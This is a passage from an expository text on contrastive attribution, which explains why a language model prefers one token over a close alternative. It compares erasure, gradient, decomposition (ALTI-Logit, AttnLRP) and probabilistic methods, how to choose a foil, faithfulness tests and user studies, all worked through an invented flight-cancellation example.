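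For erasure and gradient × input, the contrastive score is the target's score minus the foil's. Gradient norm instead requires subtracting the foil's gradient from the target's before taking the norm. Suppose an input token's gradient is (0.5, 0.3) for the target and (0.5, −0.1) for the foil. The L1 norms are 0.8 and 0.6, which differ by 0.2, but the difference between the gradients is (0, 0.4), which has a norm of 0.4.

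### Erasing words from the Oslo sentence

Suppose that after "Fog closed the runway, and the flight to Oslo was", the model gives " cancelled" a logit of 4.00 and " delayed" a logit of 3.93. The table shows invented logits after removing one word from that text.

| Word removed | " cancelled" | " delayed" | Score for " cancelled" alone | Score for " delayed" alone | Contrastive score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
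| none | 4.00 | 3.93 | | | |
| "closed" | 3.10 | 3.80 | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| "flight" | 2.00 | 1.95 | 2.00 | 1.98 | 0.02 |

For " cancelled" alone, "flight" matters more than twice as much as "closed". But "flight" supports " delayed" almost equally, so it explains hardly any of the preference between the two tokens. Without "closed", the gap changes from 0.07 in favour of " cancelled" to 0.70 in favour of " delayed", which would then be about twice as likely.

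Each contrastive erasure score compares two runs, both of which contain rounding errors. A score of 0.77 is well above the noise level of 0.375 used earlier for BF16. The score of 0.02 for "flight" is below even the FP16 level of 0.047, so it can't be distinguished from zero.

If the foil is " canceled", with a logit of 3.78, the same words account for almost none of the model's preference. Suppose removing "closed" lowers " canceled" to 2.89. The contrastive score is then 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01, because a closed runway supports a cancellation in either spelling. Evidence for the spelling would have to come from other words, such as "harbour" or "travelled" earlier in the text. The Oslo sentence has no such word, so most of the 0.22 gap may come from the model's general preference for one spelling.

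Erasure also creates odd inputs. "Fog the runway, and the flight to Oslo was" is ungrammatical, and part of the change in the gap may come from that. Setting the token's vector to zero, as Yin and Neubig did, keeps the other words in position but still gives the model an input unlike ordinary text.

### Adding up contributions inside the model

Decomposition methods leave the text intact and divide the logit gap among the calculations that produced it. Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) introduced one such method, ALTI-Logit, in *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*.

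Tracing a preference between two tokens to the input relies on the structure of the transformer, the design behind most language models. A transformer keeps a vector for each position in the text and updates it layer by layer. In each layer, an attention block adds a weighted mix of information from that position and earlier ones, and a feed-forward block adds the result of a calculation on that position alone. The last position's final vector is therefore the sum of its starting vector and everything the blocks added to it. Multiplying each part of the sum by a token's output vector gives that part's contribution to the token's logit.

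The attention block's contribution can be divided further, by the position each piece came from. But by the middle layers, the vector at the position of "runway" also contains information from "Fog" and "closed". ALTI-Logit estimates each input token's share of each position's vector, with the shares at a position adding up to 1, and divides the contribution accordingly:

C(s) = Σ c(l, j) × m(l, j, s).

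Here c(l, j) is what position j adds to the logit in layer l, m(l, j, s) is the share of that position's vector that comes from input token s, and the sum runs over all layers and positions. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, two positions add 10 and 4 to the logit of "time". "Upon" accounts for half of the first position's vector and a quarter of the second's, so it contributes 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. The contrastive score is C(s) for the target minus C(s) for the foil.

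ALTI-Logit needs only two forward passes (ordinary runs of the model), however many input tokens there are. To save time, it treats the attention weights as constants, so it can't explain why the model gave one position more weight than another. It also doesn't trace the feed-forward blocks' direct contributions back to input tokens. If a feed-forward block adds 0.3 to the gap between " cancelled" and " delayed", the method credits that 0.3 to the block, even if the block was reacting to "closed". Ferrando and colleagues recommend using the method alongside others for debugging, not as a definitive explanation.

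### Passing the gap back through the layers

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the number to be explained and passes it back through the network, one layer at a time. At each calculation, a rule divides the output's share, called its relevance, among the inputs. AttnLRP is a version for transformers. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, and You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, set out its rules:

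- **Sums:** each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added. If an output of 10 is the sum of 8 and 2 and has a relevance of 5, the inputs receive 4 and 1. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.
- **Products:** each of the two factors receives half.
- **Activation functions:** where a function changes a single number, the input receives all of the output's relevance.
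- **Normalization:** the method treats the standard deviation, which the model uses to rescale its vectors, as a constant.
- **Attention softmax:** the raw attention score s(i), which softmax turns into the attention weight A(i), receives s(i) × [R(i) − A(i) × Σ R(k)]. R(i) is the relevance of that weight, and the sum runs over all the weights at that position.

AttnLRP differs from ALTI-Logit mainly in its rules for products and softmax. Attention multiplies weights by vectors from other positions, and AttnLRP gives half of the relevance to the weights. If "closed" affected the choice mainly by increasing the attention weight on "runway", AttnLRP can credit "closed". An older version of LRP treats the weights as constants and gives all the relevance to the vectors.

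Relevance is roughly conserved on the way back, so the input tokens' scores add up to approximately the starting number. The sum is inexact because the model's built-in constants absorb some relevance and the softmax rule doesn't preserve the total. The choice of starting number matters because GPT-2's raw logit for a target can be around −100, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* warns that LRP would then mostly explain an arbitrary offset. Starting from the logit gap avoids this problem.

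AttnLRP takes one forward and one backward pass. Arras and colleagues run it with ordinary gradient software. For products, they compute half of the result normally and mark the other half as a constant. This halves the gradient without changing the result, so multiplying gradients by inputs reproduces AttnLRP's rule for products. On two models, their method was 1.5 to 2 times as fast as an earlier toolbox.

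The savings in computation matter most for long inputs. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used AttnLRP to explain why models preferred a wrong token to a better one. Inputs in one of its benchmarks, for AI agents, averaged 12,374 tokens, so erasure would have needed an average of more than 12,000 extra runs per failure.

Under the halving rule, however, LRP scores can depend on how someone wrote the program, even when its inputs and outputs are identical. In an example from You and colleagues, a program multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24. If it computes (2 × 3) × 4, the numbers receive scores of 6, 6 and 12. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), they receive 12, 6 and 6. Erasure gives each number 24 either way, because setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

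### Averaging over other words

A score from 2026 avoids both the hole that erasure leaves in the text and the rules for dividing relevance. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of a response given the full prompt with its probability when one prompt token is unknown:

A(i) = log [P(response | prompt) / P(response | prompt with token i unknown)].

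A language model doesn't report the second probability directly, but an investigator can calculate it in three steps:

1. Put every token v in the vocabulary in position i and record the probability of the response.
2. Calculate how likely v is in that position. By Bayes' rule, this is proportional to P(v | earlier tokens) × P(later prompt tokens | earlier tokens and v).
3. Average the response's probabilities, using the likelihoods from the second step as weights.

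Suppose that only "closed" and "covered" fit between "Fog" and "the runway" in the Oslo sentence, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The probability of " cancelled" is 0.30 after "closed" and 0.15 after "covered", so its weighted average is 0.24. The score of "closed" for " cancelled" is ln(0.30/0.24) = 0.22. If the probability of " delayed" is 0.28 after "closed" and 0.43 after "covered", its weighted average is 0.34, and the score of "closed" for " delayed" is ln(0.28/0.34) = −0.19. A negative score means that, on average, the words that could have stood there make the response more likely than the actual word does.

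Shilpika and colleagues define the score for one response, but subtracting the foil's score from the target's makes it contrastive. Here the difference is about 0.42, which is how much "closed" moves the log-odds of " cancelled" against " delayed", compared with a typical word in its place. This is smaller than the 0.77 from erasure because erasure compares "closed" with nothing, while this score compares it with a mixture that is already 60% "closed".

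The method has no settings to choose, but it takes a lot of computing. The Oslo prompt has 11 tokens if each word and the comma count as one. With a vocabulary of 100,000, the full calculation would require scoring 1.1 million sequences. Shilpika and colleagues suggest including only the most probable replacements, which would be much faster. They also say that the score describes the probabilities the model gives to texts, not its decision process.

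| Method | Cost for n input tokens | Main simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Erasure | n + 1 forward passes | compares the input with broken text |
| Gradient norm, gradient × input | one forward and one backward pass | describes only very small changes |
| ALTI-Logit | two forward passes | fixes the attention weights and stops at feed-forward blocks |
| AttnLRP | one forward and one backward pass | divides relevance by fixed rules |
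| Probabilistic score | n × vocabulary size sequences | leaves out how the model computed its scores |

Gradients and decompositions require access to the model's internals, while erasure and the probabilistic score need only its probabilities. For services that return only text, *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) replaces each input token with similar ones, samples many responses and measures how far their meanings shift. This shows which input tokens affect the response, but not which of the two alternatives they favour.

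For a single word choice, an investigator can count how often the target and foil appear before and after the change, then compare the logarithms of the two target-to-foil ratios. With 1,000 draws each time and counts near 300 and 280, the resulting score has a standard error of about 0.12, which is small enough to detect an effect of 0.77 but not one of 0.02.

### From two tokens to two groups

A question about meaning often concerns several tokens. An explanation of why the model favoured cancellation, for example, should cover both spellings. The logit gap extends naturally to the log-odds of a group S against the rest of the vocabulary:

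L = log [P(S) / P(rest)].

The softmax denominator is the same in both probabilities and cancels, as it does for a pair:

L = log Σ exp(z(a)) − log Σ exp(z(b)),

where a runs over the tokens in S and b over all the others. To attribute L with a gradient method, we need its gradient. Differentiating the first term gives

∇ log Σ exp(z(a)) = Σ exp(z(a)) ∇z(a) / Σ exp(z(a)) = Σ w(a) ∇z(a),

where w(a) = p(a)/P(S) is the token's share of its group's probability. The second term works the same way, with w(b) = p(b)/P(rest), so

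∇L = Σ w(a) ∇z(a) − Σ w(b) ∇z(b).

The gradient for two groups of tokens is the weighted average gradient in one group minus the weighted average gradient in the other, where each token's weight is its share of its group's probability. If each group contains one token, this is Yin and Neubig's formula.

For the cancellation group in the Oslo example, the weights are 0.30/0.54 = 0.56 for " cancelled" and 0.24/0.54 = 0.44 for " canceled". In the rest of the vocabulary, " delayed" has a weight of 0.61, " already" has 0.22 and the minor tokens together have 0.17. The second group does not have to include all of these tokens. To explain why the model scored cancellation above delay, it is better to compare the two spellings with " delayed" alone, because " already" can lead to either.

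Erasure scores a word without using the gradient, by subtracting the log-odds without the word from the log-odds with it. The two spellings lead " delayed" by 0.66 with the full input and trail it by 0.11 without "closed", so the score for "closed" is 0.77. This matches the score for " cancelled" alone because "closed" affects both spellings almost equally.

Averaging over a group of tokens can hide opposite effects on its members. Suppose an earlier "harbour" raises the logit of " cancelled" by 0.8 and lowers that of " canceled" by 1.0. The weighted average is 0.56 × 0.8 − 0.44 × 1.0, which is almost zero. "Harbour" therefore has a large effect on the spelling but almost none on how likely the model is to write that the flight was cancelled.

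LRP and ALTI-Logit need one more step because they divide up logits, and the log-odds of a group also depend on how many tokens share its probability. For any group,

log Σ exp(z(a)) = Σ w(a) z(a) + H,

where H is the entropy of the weights. The average logit of the two spellings is 3.90, slightly below the 3.93 of " delayed". Their entropy is 0.69, which brings the group's lead to 3.90 + 0.69 − 3.93 = 0.66. If a decomposition method holds the weights fixed, it can trace only the −0.03 to the input. The other 0.69 is there because cancellation has two likely spellings and " delayed" is a single token.

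### Choosing the foil

The foil should depend on the question. If the question is "Why does the text say the flight was cancelled?", the natural foil is a rival claim such as " delayed". If the question is about style, the natural foil is a rewording such as " canceled". With a foil that hardly fits, such as " purple", the explanation would again include the evidence that the sentence is about a flight.

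People often ask "why" without naming an alternative. *Why Someone Asked "Why"* (2026) studies which alternative, or foil, they have in mind and compares people's choices with those of language models on 15 short stories. Llama-3.1-70B's most common choice matched the people's in 12 stories, GPT-5.2's in 10 and Qwen2.5-7B's in only 5. A program that explains word choices could therefore easily answer a question the user didn't mean, so it should state its foil or let the user pick one.

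To explain a model's errors, Tan and colleagues found the first wrong token, then looked for a foil, an alternative token that would lead to a more correct continuation. They chose the highest-ranked foil among the model's top ten tokens. If there was none, they checked the top ten of a stronger related model, and if that also failed, they chose a foil by hand. For their main analysis, they kept only foils that put the model back on a correct path when substituted. This excluded many cases, including 67% of the failures on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

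They also required a logit gap of more than 1, partly because changing the number format could shift logit differences by about 0.5. This threshold is reasonable for studying strong preferences, but it excludes close alternatives, since at a gap of 1 the target is already 2.7 times as likely as the foil.

Explanations don't always depend heavily on the foil. In 12 failures, Tan and colleagues tried three other foils per case, and on average 7.5 of the ten input tokens that most supported the target stayed the same. Changing the foil did change the evidence in Yin and Neubig's "barking" example, but Tan and colleagues chose their foils as plausible alternatives to the same error, so those foils probably had a lot in common. The evidence should overlap much less for " delayed" and " canceled", which differ from " cancelled" in unrelated ways.

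The chosen foil has to stay the same throughout the analysis. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (2026) fixes both tokens before changing anything inside the model, because the runner-up could otherwise change along the way. Erasing a word from the input can also change the runner-up. If the foil is always the runner-up, it might be " delayed" with the full input and " canceled" after a word is removed. Subtracting the two gaps would then mix a difference in meaning with a difference in spelling.

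### Large contributions behind a small gap

The input can have a large effect on the choice even when the gap is only 0.07. The table shows two invented sets of contributions for a method whose scores add up to the gap.

| Source | Balanced evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "closed" | +0.74 | +0.04 |
| "Fog" | −0.62 | +0.01 |
| everything else | −0.05 | +0.02 |
| gap between " cancelled" and " delayed" | 0.07 | 0.07 |

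When the evidence is balanced, "closed" strongly favours " cancelled" and "Fog" favours " delayed", perhaps because fog usually lifts. When the evidence is weak, nothing in the sentence favours either word much. The output scores are the same in both cases, but a small change to the input is more likely to shift the gap between the two words by a large amount when the evidence is balanced.

Percentages of the gap would be misleading here, since "closed" would account for 1,057% of it. Contributions are clearer in logits, with separate totals for and against the target. These totals are 0.74 and 0.67 with balanced evidence, and 0.07 and 0 with weak evidence. Start-of-text tokens need separate treatment because they often receive very large scores. Tan and colleagues leave them out when they scale the colours of their charts. If an investigator does the same, the visible scores no longer add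 up to the gap.

The same input token can also both raise and lower a model's preference for one token over another. Ferrando and colleagues studied sentences like "After Lee and Evelyn went to the lake, Lee gave a grape to", where the right continuation is "Evelyn". In GPT-2 Small, some attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention block) use the earlier mention of the right name to raise its logit relative to the other name's, while other heads use the same mention to lower it. Adding up each input token's effects over the whole model hides these opposing effects.

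Tan and colleagues found a case where layers likewise favored different tokens. Qwen3-0.6B was asked to repeat the request and then suggest product names in double angle brackets. After repeating the request, it should have opened the brackets, but it wrote "First". By layer 16, the accumulated evidence slightly favored the brackets. Later layers added more evidence for "First" than for the brackets, leaving "First" ahead by 5.25. The scores of the input tokens alone barely showed this reversal.

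Contributions can also be larger than the rounding noise even when the gap between the two scores is not. With balanced evidence, the contributions of "closed" and "Fog" are both well above the BF16 noise level, so they can help explain why the two candidate words scored almost equally, even if rounding determined which one scored higher.

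## Checking contrastive attributions for accuracy and usefulness

Attribution methods always return scores, and different methods can return different scores for the same word. In the Oslo example, erasure gave "closed" a contrastive score of 0.77, while averaging over other words gave it about 0.42. Both scores fit the idea that a closed runway favours a cancellation, but a plausible explanation can still be wrong about the model. Researchers have therefore compared attributions with the words that determine the grammatically correct choice, removed the highlighted words to see whether the output changes, and tested whether explanations help people.

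### Agreement with known evidence

For most word choices, nobody knows in advance which input words the model should use, but grammar is an exception. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", the word "teenagers" requires "themselves" and rules out "herself". Yin and Neubig tested contrastive explanations on such cases from BLiMP, a collection of 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs. The two sentences in each pair are almost identical, but only one is grammatical. They chose 12 sets covering five kinds of rule and used a program to mark the word that determines the correct choice.

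| Rule | Grammatical sentence | Foil | Known evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| pronouns match the noun they refer to | "Katherine can't help herself" | "himself" | "Katherine" |
| some verbs need a living agent | "Amanda was respected by some waitresses" | "picture" | "respected" |
| "this" and "that" match their noun | "Craig explored that grocery store" | "stores" | "that" |
| words like "ever" need a suitable context | "Even these trucks have often slowed" | "ever" | "Even" |
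| verbs match their subject | "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" | "don't" | "sketch" |

They ranked the input tokens by attribution score and recorded the position where the known evidence first appeared. One of their measures is the mean reciprocal rank, the average across sentences of 1 divided by that position. If the evidence ranks first for one sentence and fourth for another, the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625.

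For both GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, a similar model with 2.7 billion parameters, contrastive explanations generally matched the known evidence better than ordinary ones, which didn't always beat random scores. For most methods, the advantage of contrast grew with the distance between the evidence and the word being explained. One would expect this if ordinary scores give too much weight to the token just before the output.

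Agreement with grammar doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, though. A program that highlighted the right word without using the model at all would get a perfect score. A faithful explanation can also score badly. If a model scores "don't" above "doesn't" after "A sketch of lights" because "lights" is plural and close by, a faithful explanation would highlight "lights", but the test counts only "sketch" as correct. The results are still some evidence of faithfulness, because the attribution methods use only the model's calculations, not rules of grammar. If they highlight the right word much more often than chance would, the model probably uses that word.

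Few choices between close alternatives have known evidence like this to check an attribution against. No rule of English determines whether fog and a closed runway should lead to " cancelled" or " delayed". For the choice between the spellings " cancelled" and " canceled", an investigator can create known evidence by adding a sentence with British spellings, such as "The harbour was grey", before the text. If this widens the gap between the two spellings' scores, a good attribution method should give "harbour" and "grey" much of the credit. The investigator has to check the gap first, because if the added sentence doesn't change it, there is no effect to attribute.

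### Removing the highlighted words

Faithfulness tests usually change the input. An investigator can remove the words the attribution scored highest and measure how much the output changes (comprehensiveness), or keep only those words and measure how much of the original output remains (sufficiency). For a contrastive explanation, the relevant output is the difference between the model's scores for the target and the foil.

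The removal test is a weak check on erasure scores for single words, because it only repeats the calculation that produced them. It is more informative for gradient and decomposition methods, which don't remove words. It is also useful for groups of words, since two words can have a joint effect that their separate scores don't show.

Like erasure, these tests create unnatural text, especially when they remove many words. If an investigator keeps only the two strongest words in the Oslo sentence, the model may have to continue from "Fog closed", and its output may not show how it handled the full sentence. A large change in output could mean that the removed words mattered, or only that the remaining text was unnatural.

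Zhao and Shan proposed a softer test in 2024. It scales each word's attribution score to between 0 and 1 and uses it to set the chance of keeping the word's vector. To test sufficiency, it keeps the vector of a word with a score of 0.9 in 90% of the trials and replaces it with zeros in the rest. To test comprehensiveness, it keeps the same vector in only 10% of the trials.

This creates a new problem, because a method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) measured this effect with Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews. The table shows some of the methods it compared, including its own, Grad-ELLM.

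| Attribution method | Expected number of words kept | Sufficiency in the uncorrected test |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |

Random scores beat six of the seven real methods, apparently because they kept so many words. Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of the words. Suppose three words have scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, which average 0.37. Raising them to the power ½ gives 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53, so the method keeps more words on average without changing their ranking. Huang and Chan repeat the test for shares from 5% to 95% and summarize the results as the area under the curve.

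With this correction, random scores no longer look good on sufficiency. Across five sets of texts, they averaged 0.427 on one model and 0.365 on the other, while the best methods averaged 0.505 and 0.467. The results for comprehensiveness are less reassuring. Grad-ELLM scored highest on both models, but on one it beat random scores by only 0.520 to 0.499, and on each model at least two established methods did worse than random.

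Most methods also beat random scores only when the test used more than half of the words. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the model needs a lot of context or because the methods rank the wrong words highest. The second would be a serious problem for explanations, since readers tend to look at the few most strongly highlighted words.

The correction makes comparisons between methods fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that text with zeroed vectors may still be unlike anything the model normally processes. They also tested ordinary attributions by measuring the change in probabilities across the whole vocabulary. A contrastive test has to measure the gap instead, because removing a word like "flight" could change the overall probabilities a lot while barely changing the gap.

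### Explaining real failures

Tan and colleagues ran the largest test of contrastive attribution on realistic tasks. They collected 926 failures on four benchmarks and used AttnLRP to explain why the model preferred a wrong token to a better one. Most of the analysis covers Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, which are much smaller than today's leading models.

| Benchmark | Task | Failures | Failures with a usable pair of tokens |
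|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 265 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | acting as an agent with tools | 300 | 17.0% |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 91 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | writing code | 270 | 19.6% |

Most failures never reached the attribution stage, mainly because no foil was found that put the model back on a correct path. This excluded between 37% and 68% of the failures. On EvalPlus, another 43% had no identifiable first wrong token. The required logit gap of more than 1 excluded none of the failures on GAIA2 and EvalPlus, 1.9% on IFEval and 13.3% on MATH. These figures are approximate, since the exclusions reported for IFEval would leave 13.5% of the failures rather than 20.8%. But they suggest that when a long text goes wrong, "why this token rather than that one?" often has no clear answer.

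Even finding the wrong token was hard. Tan and colleagues asked four large language models to locate it and had people check the cases where at least two of them agreed. On the three benchmarks with published figures, at least two models picked exactly the same token in 56% to 74% of cases, or 87% to 89% if answers up to three tokens apart count as agreement. Tan and colleagues take this as a sign of reliability. Agreement within three tokens is enough to find the right part of the text, but it is too loose for explaining a single choice, because a position three tokens away has different candidates and may need a different explanation.

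Two annotators then read the attributions and judged whether they explained each failure. On IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus, the input tokens' scores were enough to explain the failure in most cases. In one example, the prompt asked for a travel itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, and Qwen3-0.6B wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls" instead of the foil, " and". The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, as it did in Qwen3-4B, but it had no such effect in Qwen3-0.6B.

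Tan and colleagues could not explain many of the mathematics errors, even after tracing the scores through the model's layers. In one case, Qwen3-0.6B had to continue "(1.0175)^20 ≈ 1.4" and chose "0" over the correct digit, "1". The input tokens show what the model had to calculate, but not where the calculation went wrong. The researchers suggest that explaining such errors may require following individual neurons.

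The most common diagnosis was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant word, which depends on someone's opinion of how much weight the word deserved. Annotators initially gave the same diagnosis in only 39% to 58% of cases, depending on the benchmark. After discussing the categories, they agreed on 83% of a new batch of coding failures. This agreement doesn't show that the diagnoses were accurate, because annotators can consistently apply the same rule even if it is wrong about the model.

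Tan and colleagues also ran the failed IFEval prompts through larger Qwen3 models. In these models, most of the gaps shifted towards the better token, and so did the attribution scores. Part of this agreement is automatic, because AttnLRP scores add up to roughly the gap they explain, so their total usually changes sign when the gap does. A more informative result is that the instructions in the prompt clearly counted against the wrong token in the larger models, which they hadn't done in the smallest one.

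In the study's removal test, which is more direct, the researchers masked input tokens one at a time for each of 60 failures, starting with the highest-scoring token, until the wrong token was no longer the model's first choice.

| Method | Average number of tokens masked | Cases where the first choice changed |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 1.7 | 100% |
| CP-LRP, a related method | 2.0 | 100% |
| Gradient | 3.7 | 96.7% |

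AttnLRP and CP-LRP found influential tokens faster than plain gradients did, which supports using them. The low number of masked tokens is harder to interpret, because Tan and colleagues didn't report how many randomly chosen tokens would have had the same effect. They also counted any change in the model's first choice as a fix, even if the new choice wasn't the foil. By that standard, a change from " cancelled" to " canceled" would count as a success for an explanation of why the model preferred " cancelled" to " delayed".

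### What the minimum gap means for near-ties

Tan and colleagues set a minimum gap of 1 to guard against shifts of about 0.5 between number formats such as FP16 and int8, a coarser 8-bit format that lets models run with fewer computing resources. The precaution makes sense if an investigator uses a compressed copy of the model to explain text that the original system wrote. An investigator who uses the same format as the original system can measure that format's noise level and set a lower minimum.

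In the Oslo example, this minimum rules out both interesting foils, " delayed" and " canceled", and leaves only " already". So the study gives no direct evidence that contrastive attribution works for near-ties, or for most other close alternatives.

Its removal test wouldn't work well for them either. When the gap is 0.07, almost any change to the input can reverse the order. Suppose removing any one of the less important words shifts the gap by about 0.2, towards " cancelled" for half of them and towards " delayed" for the other half. Removing one of these words at random would then put " delayed" first half the time. If removing "closed" also puts " delayed" first, that is no evidence that "closed" was important.

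The size of the change is more informative. Removing "closed" shifts the gap by 0.77, almost four times as much as removing a typical word in this example. An investigator should therefore report the size of the shift and compare it with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen words. Averaging over several natural replacements, such as "Fog covered the runway", would also reduce the risk of measuring the effect of broken grammar.

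### Whether contrast helps people predict the model

Even an accurate explanation may not help anyone. Yin and Neubig tested whether explanations help with 10 graduate students in machine learning, who made 4,000 judgements in total. The students saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, and guessed which one GPT-2 had preferred. Some saw no explanation, and others saw ordinary or contrastive scores for the input words. Half of the 20 word pairs came from BLiMP, and the other half were pairs that GPT-2 often confused, which makes them similar to close alternatives. They also balanced the sentences so that GPT-2 was right half the time.

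| Explanation | Correct guesses | When GPT-2 was right | When GPT-2 was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| gradient × input, ordinary | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

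Using a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and word pairs, Yin and Neubig report that contrast significantly improved accuracy for both methods. But the improvements are very small. The percentages correspond to 800 judgements per row, so contrast added 13 correct guesses for gradient × input and 12 for erasure. A simple calculation gives each difference a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself, so a bigger study could easily find no effect or a larger one.

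Contrast seems to have helped mainly when GPT-2 was wrong, which is when people most need an explanation. But participants' accuracy in those cases only rose to 52.3%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. With erasure, contrast raised the share of explanations that participants called useful by 18 percentage points, but the share of correct guesses by only 1.5. Participants did guess better when they found an explanation useful, so their ratings had some value, but an explanation that people rate as useful may still add little understanding.

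Any explanation the students saw was for the sentence they were judging. The results therefore show how much an explanation reveals about one choice, but not whether people learn anything that helps them predict the model's next choice without an explanation.

### Ordinary and contrastive explanations in text classification

In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) found much less difference between the two kinds of explanation. They studied models trained to sort texts into categories, such as short biographies by medical occupation. For each text, they measured how similarly an ordinary explanation of the chosen category and a contrastive one ranked the words. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings. The ranges below cover three sizes of each model.

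| Model | Five medical occupations | Eight classes of animal |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 0.88 to 0.93 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 to 0.78 | 0.70 to 0.86 |
| T5 | 0.38 to 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.79 |

They also asked people to mark the words in 100 biographies that showed someone's occupation. One group marked words that explained why the person was, say, a surgeon, and another marked words that explained why the person was a surgeon rather than a physician. The contrastive group marked four words on average, compared with eight in the other group. But the two groups agreed with each other about as well as people within each group did, and contrastive model explanations matched the human ones no better than ordinary model explanations did.

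The small number of categories could explain part of the difference from Yin and Neubig's results. With only two categories, evidence for one is normally evidence against the other. If removing "wonderful" from a film review lowers the "positive" logit by 0.5 and raises the "negative" logit by 0.5, the word's contrastive score is 1.0 and its non-contrastive score is 0.5. If removing any other word also shifts the two logits by equal and opposite amounts, every score doubles and the ranking of the words stays the same. In Eberle and colleagues' tests on positive and negative texts, contrastive and non-contrastive explanations were almost identical.

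The number of categories can't be the whole explanation, because RoBERTa's correlations were higher with eight categories than with five. The evidence shared by the target and foil probably matters more. A language model's logit for " cancelled" includes a lot of evidence that also supports " delayed", such as the grammar of the sentence, and contrast removes it. A model trained only to recognize occupations doesn't need to predict grammar, so contrast has less to remove. The results for T5 fit this account, since T5 was the only one of the three models that produced its answer as text. But T5 also differs from the others in design, which could also explain its results.

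Eberle and colleagues also found that the two kinds of explanation differed more when the top two categories had similar probabilities. For RoBERTa with layer-wise relevance propagation, the correlation between the model's certainty and the similarity of the explanations was 0.6 to 0.73. This suggests that choosing a foil matters most when the scores are close, but it doesn't show that the contrastive explanation is more accurate.

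The biographies also show why agreement with people is a poor test of accuracy. In the data, 91% of the nurses were women and 85% of the surgeons were men. For these two occupations, the five highest-scoring words in the model explanations often included words that indicate gender, which people never marked. If a model uses "she" to identify nurses, a faithful explanation has to include that word, even though this makes the explanation less similar to a human one.

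### Showing people probabilities and alternatives

A simpler approach is to show people the model's scores and let them interpret them, but this has mixed results. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, asked 192 people eight difficult yes-or-no questions about medicine. Everyone saw the same answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong, and could check them online. One group saw the answers with less probable words highlighted in darker red.

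| | No highlighting | Highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 73.0% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 82.7% | 88.6% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 51.7% | 57.3% |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 64.8% |

The highlighting made people more likely to agree with the AI, although it was meant to make them more careful. Agreement rose by almost the same amount whether the AI was right or wrong, so people didn't answer more accurately. Some participants used the colours to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise". Villavicencio and colleagues also tested a diagram that gave each step of the argument its own uncertainty score. People who saw it were less likely to open the links or search the web, perhaps because looking at the diagram already felt like checking.

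The highlighting didn't distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts. In the Oslo example, " cancelled" would get an uncertainty of 0.70, of which 0.24 comes from another spelling of the same word. A reader would see a dark red word without knowing that " delayed" was the alternative worth checking. This may be one reason the colours didn't help, although the experiment didn't test it.

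Showing the alternatives themselves can help with some questions. *Beyond One Output* (Reif, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents GROVE, a tool that merges many answers to the same prompt into one diagram. Words that several answers share appear once, and lines branch off where the answers differ. Three experiments with 40 to 47 participants each compared the diagram with a plain list of the answers. Participants were 12 percentage points more accurate with the diagram when judging which of two sets of answers was more varied. They were more accurate with the list by 6 points on questions about the content of one set, and by 10 points when finding specific differences between two sets.

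A diagram of branches therefore seems useful for finding where a model could have chosen a different word, and full sentences are better for finding out what would have changed. For a single word, an investigator could show " cancelled" and " delayed" as branches and put a few complete continuations under each. Most of GROVE's users liked the idea of combining the two views, but Reif and colleagues didn't test whether combining them improved accuracy.

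The most encouraging result is that programmers worked faster and made more targeted corrections when AI-suggested code highlighted the tokens they would most likely change. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) tested this with 30 programmers, using a separate model to predict the likely edits. It compared these highlights with highlights of the least probable tokens and with no highlights. The participants also asked for explanations of the highlights.

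Low probability is an unreliable sign that code needs correction. A model may split its probability between two equally good names for a variable, or give high probability to a line that doesn't do what the programmer wants. For ordinary text, the closest equivalent to highlighting code that needs correction would be to highlight a word only when one of its close alternatives would make a competing claim, and to show that claim. A useful experiment would compare this with highlighting by probability alone and count how many false statements readers catch with each.

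## Grouping tokens by the evidence that separates them

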